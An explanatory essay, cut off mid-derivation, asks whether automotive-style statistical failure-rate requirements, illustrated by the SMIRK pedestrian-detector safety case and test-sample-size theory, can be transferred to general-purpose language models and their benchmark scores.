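# Statistical performance requirements for general-purpose AI: does the automotive model transfer?

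## What a performance requirement over an input distribution says

A statistical performance requirement limits how often a system may fail under stated conditions. Car engineers use such requirements for perception systems, the software that identifies objects around a vehicle from camera, radar or laser data. A requirement might cap the share of pedestrians that a detector misses on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Engineers then test the detector on a sample of scenes from those conditions to check whether it meets the cap. A common measure for language models is their score on a fixed set of test questions. Both tests produce a percentage, but how similar they are depends on what else the requirement specifies.

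### From a rule to a rate

Conventional safety engineering starts from a complete specification. ISO 26262, the international standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, assumes that each software component has a full specification, so that a reviewer can trace its behaviour back to a safety requirement and from there to a hazard. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) pointed out that machine-learned perception breaks this assumption. Developers train a detector on example images, and nobody can write down the rule the examples stand in for.

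A dictionary definition is not enough to specify what counts as a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) tries "a person going on foot", then rewords it to match what the engineers meant. The original wording would exclude a child sitting on the kerb, for example. Breaking the concept into parts does not help either, because a rule that asks for legs, arms, a torso and a head needs a definition of a leg in terms of pixels, which is just as hard to give. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem. Some partial rules are still usable; for example, Salay and colleagues suggest discarding any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall.

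Practitioners report the same trouble. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies and found that they struggled to write requirements in advance and relied on driving scenarios and descriptions of operating conditions. One participant thought that breaking requirements down in the classical way could not capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour. Another did break them down, starting from a maximum rate of one collision in a billion hours, which the engineers then divide among the parts of the system.

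### The parts of the requirement

A *distribution-relative requirement* requires showing, with confidence $1-\alpha$, that the probability of failure on demands drawn from distribution $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

A *demand* is one unit of use that can succeed or fail, and the failure probability a requirement allows depends on the unit chosen. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a camera system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The probability that the system misses the sign must be below 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation with a sign present. The neural network inside the system is allowed to miss the sign in 1 image in 10, because the software examines 12 images and confirms the sign once 6 of them contain a detection. If misses in the 12 images are independent of each other, the probability of seven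 or more is about 5 in 100,000, well below the limit. Fog or a dirty lens could break this independence assumption by affecting all 12 images at once.

The distribution $D$ determines which demands occur and how often, so a result obtained on one distribution may not hold on another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) illustrates this with a detector that finds cars in laser scans. Patel and Jung chose a cut-off for discarding uncertain detections, with a statistical guarantee that wrong detections would stay within a limit. They set it on near cars and applied it unchanged to far ones, then did the same from clear weather to rain. When they counted every frame as an independent observation, the detector exceeded some of the limits in both cases. In rain, this happened even though a standard measure of how well the uncertainty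 score separates right from wrong detections did not fall. But frames from one recording resemble each other, and when they counted whole recordings instead, their two public datasets held too few to show that any limit was met or broken.

A requirement has to define *failure* carefully, or a system can meet it without being useful. Patel and Jung's target caps the share of wrong detections among those the system accepts, so a detector that accepts almost nothing meets it. They therefore report how many correct detections each cut-off keeps, and the cut-offs that met the limit after a move had discarded most of the correct detections. A language model could likewise meet a limit on wrong answers by declining every question, so whoever writes the requirement has to decide whether a refusal counts as a failure.

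A *grader* must then judge each output. The grader, which reliability engineers call the oracle, may be a person, a program or another model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a failure from the grader's judgement of it, because a grader can miss real failures and mark down acceptable answers. For a detector, the grader compares the output boxes with labels that people drew by hand, but for the tone of an email there may be no agreed label.

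The limit $\varepsilon$ comes from outside the test. In Pai's case, aviation guidance allows a minor failure condition once in 1,000 flight hours, and a safety analysis assigns part of that allowance to the sign detector. Car makers do something similar under ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. They derive targets for components from a judgement about acceptable risk for the whole vehicle.

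The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the system's true failure rate, while the confidence level sets how strong the evidence must be that the system meets it. If a system's true failure rate exceeds the limit, a valid test procedure at 95% confidence will accept it at most one time in twenty. Zhao gives the hypothetical example of a customer-support service that is required to fail seriously in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. In testing, its estimated rate is 1.8%, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 2.9%. Because the bound is above the limit, the evidence does not support acceptance, although the service may in fact meet the requirement. More testing reduces this uncertainty, but it does not correct for a sample from the wrong distribution or a grader with a consistent bias.

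For a system that always responds to the same input in the same way, the failure probability is a sum over all possible inputs:

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{x} P(x)\,F(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the next demand is $x$, and $F(x)$ equals 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 if it does not. Take a toy detector that meets only three kinds of demand: a pedestrian in daylight (70% of demands), at dusk (25%) and at night (5%). It finds every pedestrian in daylight and at dusk and misses every one at night. Then

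$$p_{\text{fail}} = 0.70 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.05.$$

The detector meets a limit of 10% but not a limit of 1%. Real detectors find some pedestrians at night and miss others, so engineers replace the 0 or 1 for each kind of demand with a failure rate for that kind. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does the same for workflows that combine several language models. It groups demands by difficulty and weights each group by its share of use.

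### Permitted conditions and their frequencies

Car engineers call the conditions under which a driving system is designed to work its *operational design domain*, or ODD. Most use the definition from SAE International, an engineering society, which covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and features of the road and traffic. These limits can be enforced because the vehicle can stop operating when it reaches them. According to Hawkins in *Defining the operating environment*, developers must show that the vehicle drives safely inside the ODD, notices when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a human driver.

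A system's failure rate depends on its *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the demands it meets in use, as well as on its ODD. The idea comes from software reliability engineering, where John Musa described it in 1993, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) applies it to neural networks that classify images. Suppose the toy detector's ODD permits daylight, dusk and night. A taxi firm that works night shifts might have a profile of 10% daylight, 20% dusk and 70% night. The failure rate would then be 70%, compared with 5% before, even though the detector and the ODD are the same. This is why Zhao treats reliability as a property of a system together with its users.

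Writers on automotive safety do not always separate the ODD from the input distribution. Hawkins cites a list of ODD contents by Koopman and Fratrik that includes the expected distribution of rare elements such as toll booths and police traffic stops, and Pai counts the input probabilities as part of a properly defined ODD. Car engineers also do not know the exact distribution. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) at the supplier Bosch argue that any description of it must be coarse, because the possible combinations of pixels are practically endless. The distribution also changes over time. For example, electric scooters appeared on the roads after developers had assembled many of the datasets, and a detector would generally mistake their riders for pedestrians. The automotive model therefore relies on an approximate distribution,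 but it applies to a physical activity with a boundary that somebody can describe and a vehicle can, at least in principle, stay within.

### Averages, worst cases and attackers

The sum above is an average, so good performance on common demands can hide total failure on rare ones. Under a *worst-case* requirement, the system must succeed on every input in a stated set. The toy detector fails such a requirement under any profile because it always fails in one permitted condition. Engineers can write some worst-case requirements precisely, such as that a classification must not change when every pixel changes by less than a given amount. A system can meet this requirement even when its original classification is wrong. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) contrasts this kind of property with the goal that a perception system detect everything that matters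 for driving, which has no formal statement.

A requirement can also cap the failure rate in each *slice*, a part of the test data that engineers report separately, such as rain or night. Such a cap is stricter than a limit on the average failure rate but weaker than a worst-case requirement. Patel and Jung apply their target this way, to every condition within the ODD. A plain failure rate also ignores severity, because it counts every failure equally. Safety engineers commonly measure risk as exposure times severity, so a rare event with grave consequences can matter as much as a frequent mild one, as Abrecht and colleagues note.

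Averages also assume that demands arrive independently of the system's weaknesses. An *adaptive attacker*, who changes the input in response to what the system does, breaks that assumption. Someone who wants the toy detector to fail and learns that it is blind at night will show it only night scenes, so the failure rate for that person is 100% whatever the ordinary profile is. Zhao therefore excludes attackers from his reliability claims and assigns them to a separate security argument with its own worst-case reasoning. This separation seems tolerable for a pedestrian detector, since most pedestrians want to be seen. It is a bigger problem for a language model that some users are trying to make misbehave, because the failures they seek may be the ones a requirement most needs to cover.

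### Testing for faults and testing for acceptance

The meaning of a test result also depends on how the testers chose their cases. Testers use *fault-finding tests* to provoke failures whose causes developers can then repair, so they pick hard or suspicious inputs. *Acceptance tests* estimate how the system will perform in service, so their inputs must represent those it will meet there. Zhao compares fault-finding tests to driving practice, where an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance tests to the driving examination. A tester hunting for faults in the toy detector would sensibly run most of the day's tests on night scenes and might see 80% of those tests fail, but that is a poor estimate of the failure rate for a driver who meets night scenes 5% of the time.

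The number of faults does not determine the failure rate either. Zhao describes Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

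Testers can sometimes make one set of tests serve both purposes by drawing difficult cases more often than users meet them and then weighting the results to match the operational profile. To do this, they must know how much more often they drew each kind of case, and the weighting cannot correct for a kind of demand that they never tested.

### Language models and benchmark scores

A language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. Developers release a *general-purpose model* for many uses that they do not list in advance, from translation to legal drafting. Other companies build services on it. Each service is a *deployment*, with its own users, instructions, tools and safeguards. An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *Automated Evaluation of Large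 Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, adds that an agent works autonomously towards a goal and decides for itself how to reach it.

Every part of the requirement becomes harder to specify. A demand may be one question, a whole conversation or an agent's complete task. When it is a complete task, Zhao observes, the final answer can be right even though an intermediate step did damage. The same question can be worded in many ways. Most models also generate text partly at random, so $F(x)$ becomes the probability of failing on $x$ instead of 0 or 1.

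The usual test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure, and the usual result is a *pass rate*, the share of tasks that the system passes. A model that passes 900 of 1,000 questions fails 10% of them, but the score alone doesn't show which input distribution that failure rate applies to, so it isn't enough to show that the model meets a requirement with $\varepsilon = 0.10$. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and notes that evaluators often report one number without making clear which they mean. Estimates for the wider population need wider error margins because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it. That population still consists of questions like those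 in the benchmark, and a hospital's or a bank's questions may be quite different.

A model's overall accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of questions it receives. Zhao reports an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, about 87% of the answers would be correct. If the proportions were reversed, about 59% would be correct. Neither mix came from usage records, and the scores do not include one, so these figures only illustrate the effect of the mix.

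A pass rate alone also omits other parts of a requirement. It does not show how often the grader erred or whether a refusal counted against the model, and it gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a disclosed bank balance. Nor does it establish what rate is good enough, which somebody has to decide from the consequences of failure. The rate may also have been measured on a configuration that no customer uses, since a deployment adds its own instructions, filters and documents.

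None of this is a defect in a benchmark built to compare models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes such tests as a common tool that cannot meet every evaluation objective, and the International Network's guide does not cover how to interpret results. Zhao accepts that benchmark results can support a claim about reliability if someone has justified the link between the test questions and the intended use. The problem arises when people base a release or purchase decision on a pass rate without justifying that link.

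Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a general-purpose model can meet a requirement of this form. The safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian detector, shows whether engineers can fill in every part for a single narrow system. Statistical theory gives the most that a passed test can establish if its assumptions hold. Conceptual arguments, such as the claim that the form fails for open-ended systems, address whether the input distribution $D$ exists at all when nobody has listed the uses, but they cannot measure how much harm an approximate $D$ would do. Documents from developers, regulators and buyers show which pass rates already serve as requirements. Audits of benchmarks show how far a score can differ from the ability it is supposed to measure.

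Experiments with attackers measure how often a model fails under deliberate attack, given the methods and number of attempts the experimenters allowed. Comparisons across languages, tasks and repeated runs show variation that a single average hides, and studies of automated graders measure the graders' error. Only records of real use provide direct evidence of the operational profile, and they cover the past use of particular services. Requirements written for one deployment can show whether a narrower use restores the boundary that the general-purpose model lacks.

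## A worked safety case for a pedestrian detector

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that stops a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Swedish researchers and engineers built it so that others could study a complete *safety case*, the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues present the case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) and have released the code and data.

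The safety case combines two sets of guidance. Under ISO 21448, developers look for hazardous scenarios, change the design, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learned components, divides the work into six stages and prescribes 34 items of evidence.

### The road, the detector and the targets

SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane rural road with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. The car travels at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so they could finish the whole case.

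A radar detects objects ahead, and software estimates how soon the car would hit them. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the filter, then checks whether the detected figure resembles those in the training images. It compresses and reconstructs the figure, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the figure is unfamiliar. The car does not brake for figures that the filter rejects.

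The team identified two hazards. The system could miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. That could be fatal too, and the driver would have no chance to counteract it. The main targets require the detector to:

- identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy;
- miss pedestrians within 50 m at most 7% of the time;
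- produce no more than 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m;
- miss a pedestrian within 80 m no more than once in five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences.

The detector must also recognise upright pedestrians within 50 m whatever their pose, size or appearance. These requirements have no permitted failure rate, so they read like worst-case requirements, but the team tested them by comparing average results across data slices. None of the targets specifies a confidence level.

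### Images that stand in for the road

The ODD describes a road, but the detector learns from images, so the developers also wrote requirements for the data. They adapted most of these from 2020 work by Gauerhof and colleagues on detecting pedestrians at crossings. The data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Relevant images show a road within the ODD, from the position of the car's camera. A complete set shows pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m and at every angle, includes some who are partly hidden, and covers speeds from standing still to running. Balance refers to how the data represent gender and age. For accuracy, the box around a pedestrian must contain the whole figure and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that could contain it.

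The team generated the images with a simulator. They ran eight human figures from its catalogue through 616 scenarios each, with different speeds, directions and starting distances. They also used five basic shapes, such as cones and cylinders, as objects the car should not brake for. Three human figures went into the development data and two into the developers' own tests. The last three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, appeared only in the verification data. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network led the verification.

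This separation prevents the detector from passing by memorising figures, but the verification set is less varied than its size suggests. Its 208,884 images come from 1,888 scripted runs with three people and two shapes. About 97% of the images show a pedestrian, a far higher share than a driver on a country road would see. The proportions of men, women and children in the full dataset roughly follow those in fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, with extra women to reduce a possible gender bias. The data therefore cover much of the ODD without following an operational profile.

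The team also checked the images against the ODD. They plotted the pedestrians' distances and positions, and recorded the usual range of colours so that a night scene would stand out. But the scripts used only speeds from 1 to 4 metres per second, so they included no stationary pedestrians, which the completeness requirement covers. The later driving tests did include them. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that few other projects document such checks. It finds that most work on driving datasets concentrates on size, sensors and particular tasks, and gives little guidance on how to turn safety properties into measurable limits backed by evidence.

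### Which targets SMIRK met

Borg and colleagues conclude that the detector and filter together met every requirement on the verification data. These are their figures for the four main targets:

| Measure | Limit in the test | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
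| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The test's limit for sequences is looser than the written requirement. The requirement is that 99% of sequences contain no more than one miss, so only 1% may contain two or more, but the test allowed 3%. With the filter, 2.3% of sequences failed. Without it, the sequences were well within the limit, but the detector produced too many false detections. Neither version met all four targets as written.

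The first and third rows also depend on the mix of images. The test divides the number of pedestrians found by the number of images, including those with no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. False detections are more sensitive to the mix. Borg and colleagues attribute roughly half of the detector's 330 false detections to pyramids. Only 5,880 of the images within 80 m contain no pedestrian, so the detector alone made a mistake on nearly 3% of those, compared with 0.21% of all images. The same detector would have done worse on a test set with more objects and fewer people.

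Performance fell most on partly hidden pedestrians, which the team defined as figures touching the edge of the image. The system with the filter missed 22% of them, although this slice had only 1,031 images. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome slice, but most of those errors involved children more than 80 m away, beyond the range the targets cover. Within 80 m, the system found the child in 99.4% of images.

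The construction worker fared worse. The filter raised the number of images in which the system missed him from 54 to 2,600, and this increase accounts for 92% of all the misses the filter added. Nearly all of these misses were within 50 m, where the published counts imply that the system missed him in about 9% of images. This does not violate the 7% limit, which applies only to the average across all figures, but another requirement is that appearance should not matter. The training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the filter may have treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. Each slice contains only one figure, so the data cannot show whether his clothes or something else about him caused the misses.

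The team then tested the complete system in the simulator. They reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two, although the detector made no error in either. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and barely slowed before the impact. The car never braked for the basic shapes.

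### Where the numbers came from

The 93% target comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues reused it, then checked it in a feasibility study and later in the system tests. These checks show that a detector could reach the target and that the simulated car usually stopped in time. But nobody had calculated how many deaths or injuries a 93% accurate detector would allow, so the checks do not show that the remaining failures would be acceptable on a road.

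An earlier study of networks that monitor other networks inspired the limits on misses and false detections. The much stricter limit on false detections is consistent with the team's judgement that drivers cannot counteract ghost braking, but no calculation links the two. A detector could also satisfy the limit on misses while breaking the rule on sequences. If it missed exactly 7% of pedestrians and its misses were independent, about 4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses.

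Pai makes a similar criticism of the work by Gauerhof and colleagues, which gives reasons for its choice of measures and values but explains little about how they follow from safety objectives.

### Deriving a miss rate from a safety objective

Pai instead starts with a tolerable failure rate and derives the neural network's requirement from it. In the No Entry sign example, pilots also look for the signs themselves, so the safety assessment classes a failure of the warning as minor, which allows up to $10^{-3}$ failures per flight hour.

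An earlier study of the system divided this allowance among possible causes using a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole. It allotted $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight to missed signs. Pai takes this figure as given and halves it to get the limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and involves two signs.

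The next step is to work out how many images the system can examine. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the camera must detect a sign from 85 m away. The pilot takes three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 m, and braking takes another 20 m. That leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. The system examines 12 images in that time and needs detections in six of them, so seven or more misses mean that it fails to confirm the sign. If each image has the same probability $p$ of a miss and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

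$$P(\text{missed sign}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $i$ misses. The sum reaches the limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ when $p$ is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. If confirmation required only five detections, $p$ could be as high as about 0.18, whereas requiring seven would lower the maximum to about 0.087. Requiring fewer detections would also make false warnings more likely. Pai leaves false detections out of the calculation and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

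The assumption of independence is a more serious problem, because consecutive images of the same sign look alike even when the weather and the lens are clear. Pai accepts that the assumption is false but argues that it can still be used to set the requirement, as long as testers do not use it to verify the system. In the extreme case, a network could miss one sign in ten in all 12 images and detect the others every time. It would meet the single-image requirement of 0.1 but still miss 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Testers therefore also have to check the limit for whole taxi operations on realistic sequences, as Pai requires.

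With the filter, SMIRK missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 m. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more. The actual figure was 2.3%, roughly six times as high. One likely reason is that once the filter rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object in every later image.

Pai's derivation is still more informative than a borrowed percentage, because a critic can dispute each step and recalculate the result. If regulators classed the failure as more serious, for example, the allowance and the permitted miss rate would both shrink.

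### Breaking down a limit for the whole vehicle

Pai could start from an allowance that aviation guidance had set and an earlier study had divided, but car makers have less to work with. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, adapts the older safety standards to machine learning. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, object that the specification assumes developers have already divided the vehicle's risk limit into targets for the AI component. ISO 21448 suggests doing this for highly automated vehicles, but they find its guidance on how to do it vague.

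Their own method comes from the development of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. It begins with the injury rate of human drivers. In an illustrative example, accident statistics record 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of driving, or $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. The automated system has to do better than this by a chosen safety factor. Engineers then list the hazardous scenarios and estimate the injury rate from each. For a sudden event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the lane, the calculation is

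$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_{\text{scenario}} \times p_{\text{behaviour}} \times p_{\text{collision}} \times p_{\text{injury}}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{scenario}}$ is how often the event occurs per hour, and the other terms are the probabilities that the system responds dangerously, that this leads to a collision, and that the collision injures someone. Suppose engineers allow $10^{-9}$ severe injuries per hour from pedestrians stepping out, and a pedestrian steps out once every 100,000 hours. If half of all failures to react lead to a collision and half of those collisions cause a severe injury, the system must not fail to react in more than 4 of every 10,000 such encounters.

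The limit for each sensor depends on how the system combines them. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never fails, another fails once and the third fails twice. If their failures are independent, the estimated probability that the combined system fails is about 1 in 90,000. Demonstrating this by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The smaller test relies on the same kind of assumption as Pai's calculation, although there is better reason to expect independent failures from a camera, a radar and a laser scanner than from 12 images taken by one camera.

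The criticism of the standards applies less directly to SMIRK, a Level 1 system, because Werling and colleagues say that these problems do not arise at Levels 0 to 2, where the driver remains in charge. Developers at those levels can limit how strongly the system steers or brakes, rely on the driver to handle the remaining risk, and test the whole vehicle on the road. But SMIRK always brakes at full force, and its developers judged that a driver could not counteract ghost braking, so a limit calculated from the expected harm would have been useful for that hazard.

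### What the template relies on

SMIRK's developers could state the boundary of its inputs because nothing appears in the simulator unless a script puts it there. Borg and colleagues also regard this as a weakness, because the detector had little to learn from about what isn't a pedestrian. Its training data included only a cylinder and the empty landscape as negative examples. Real roads would be far more varied, although developers could still describe the type of road, the speed and the weather.

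A stated boundary is useful only if the system can detect when it has crossed it. An early version of SMIRK's filter examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not separate the basic shapes from pedestrians because the background obscured the difference. The final version examines only the area around the detected figure, which makes it better at rejecting strange objects but poorly suited to detecting that the car has left its ODD. It also does not check anything closer than 10 m, where the team found it unreliable.

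The tests need correct labels too. The simulator records exactly which pixels belong to a pedestrian, whereas people have to label photographs of real roads. Even with perfect labels, the scoring rule affects the result. SMIRK's tests count a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. In one image, the predicted box failed this test because a bit of the pedestrian below the visible arm, probably a single pixel, made the true box much larger. The test counted this as a false detection, although braking would have been right.

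A limit tied to harm requires a reasonably stable link between a failure and its consequences. For a car that fails to brake, engineers can use accident records and crash simulations to estimate how often a collision at a given speed causes a severe injury. Pai depends on estimates of this kind, as do Werling and colleagues, and both also need to know how often the dangerous situation arises.

The template also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the system. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, and SMIRK's developers gave security a low priority for that reason. SMIRK's 3.2% miss rate comes from simulated pedestrians who follow a script, so it doesn't estimate how often the detector would miss someone who chose their clothing to fool it.

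## What statistical theory lets a passed test show

SMIRK's targets specified failure rates but no confidence level, so they do not determine how many test images would have been enough. Statistical theory can supply that number, most simply for a system that passes every test.

### How many tests without a failure

Suppose testers draw $n$ demands independently from the operational profile and the system fails none of them. If its true failure rate were $\varepsilon$, the probability of such a clean run would be $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and a higher failure rate would make it less likely still. The testers can claim with confidence $1-\alpha$ that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$ once this probability is no greater than $\alpha$:

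$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the number of failure-free demands needed is close to $3/\varepsilon$ for any small limit. The table's last column applies each limit to a service that handles a billion demands a day.

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free tests needed | Failures a day at the limit |
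|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 1 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands. Passing a test of 1,000 questions without a failure supports an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which would allow 3 million failures a day at a billion queries. That many failures may be acceptable if they are clumsy sentences, but not if they are instructions that help someone make a weapon.

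These are minimum sample sizes. If the testers allow one failure, the 1% limit needs 473 tests instead of 299, and if they allow two, it needs 628. If each slice has its own limit, each needs a sample of this size. A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. Even at 0.1% the chance is 74%, so a developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a system with a failure rate much lower than 1%.

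### Test miles and flight hours

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

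Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit, because a precise estimate requires observing many deaths. With $x$ deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so Kalra and Paddock think a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate acceptable rates for them.

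In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones calls the 400-year figure silly because nothing restricts the fleet to 100 cars. He calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. His objection to the number of years is fair, but the larger fleet would still have to drive the same total number of miles. It would also put many people at risk before anyone had shown the cars to be safe. Language models are easier to test in this respect, because a developer can run millions of prompts at once without endangering anyone. It is harder to find millions of prompts that represent real use and to grade every answer correctly.

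Aviation had faced the same problem decades earlier, with a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this limit as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But demonstrating it by the formula above would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, likewise found that the standard methods required impractical amounts of testing.

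Repairing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command system that developers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 time units. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them removes less of the risk.

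### Adding what engineers knew before the test

The RAND calculation uses only the miles driven. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) object in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that nobody would put a car on the road without other grounds for thinking it safe. For example, a car might have a simple backup system that stops it, and engineers may be able to verify that system by conventional methods.

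Bayesian statistics can combine such grounds with test results. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence arrives. With few or no failures in the data, however, the answer depends heavily on the exact prior, which is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for only part of it, such as 90% confidence that the car has met a stated engineering goal. They then calculate the result for the least favourable prior that fits this belief. If the assessor's confidence in meeting a goal $g$ is $\theta$, and the tests produce no failures, their result simplifies to approximately

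$$n \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon-g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\theta)}{\alpha\,\theta}\right).$$

In their example, the limit is the human death rate and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the goal is met needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The formula implies that an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no miles at all, so the conclusion can depend largely on the prior. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor gave no reason to believe one.

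The RAND confidence figure describes how rarely the test would accept a system that breaks the limit, whereas Zhao and colleagues calculate the probability that the system meets the limit, given the record and the prior. Their method also requires many more miles once failures occur. To support a claim that cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths in testing, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in the RAND analysis.

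A strong prior is hard to justify for a language model. If a payment program blocks every transfer above a fixed amount, engineers can verify that rule separately from the model that requests the transfers. They have no similar way to verify that the model will never give dangerous advice. Anyone who based the prior on good scores from earlier tests would have to show why those tests were relevant, and the same question applies to the new test.

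### Tests that differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the test demands come from the same distribution as the demands in use. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of demand $x$ in the test and $Q(x)$ its probability in use. The *total variation distance* measures how far apart the two distributions are:

$$d(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

The difference between the failure rate in use and the rate in the test is the sum of $(Q(x)-P(x))\,F(x)$ over all demands, where $F(x)$ is the probability of failing on $x$. This sum is largest if the system always fails on the demands that are more common in use than in the test and never fails on the others. It then equals the total variation distance, so

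$$p_{\text{use}} \le p_{\text{test}} + d(P,Q).$$

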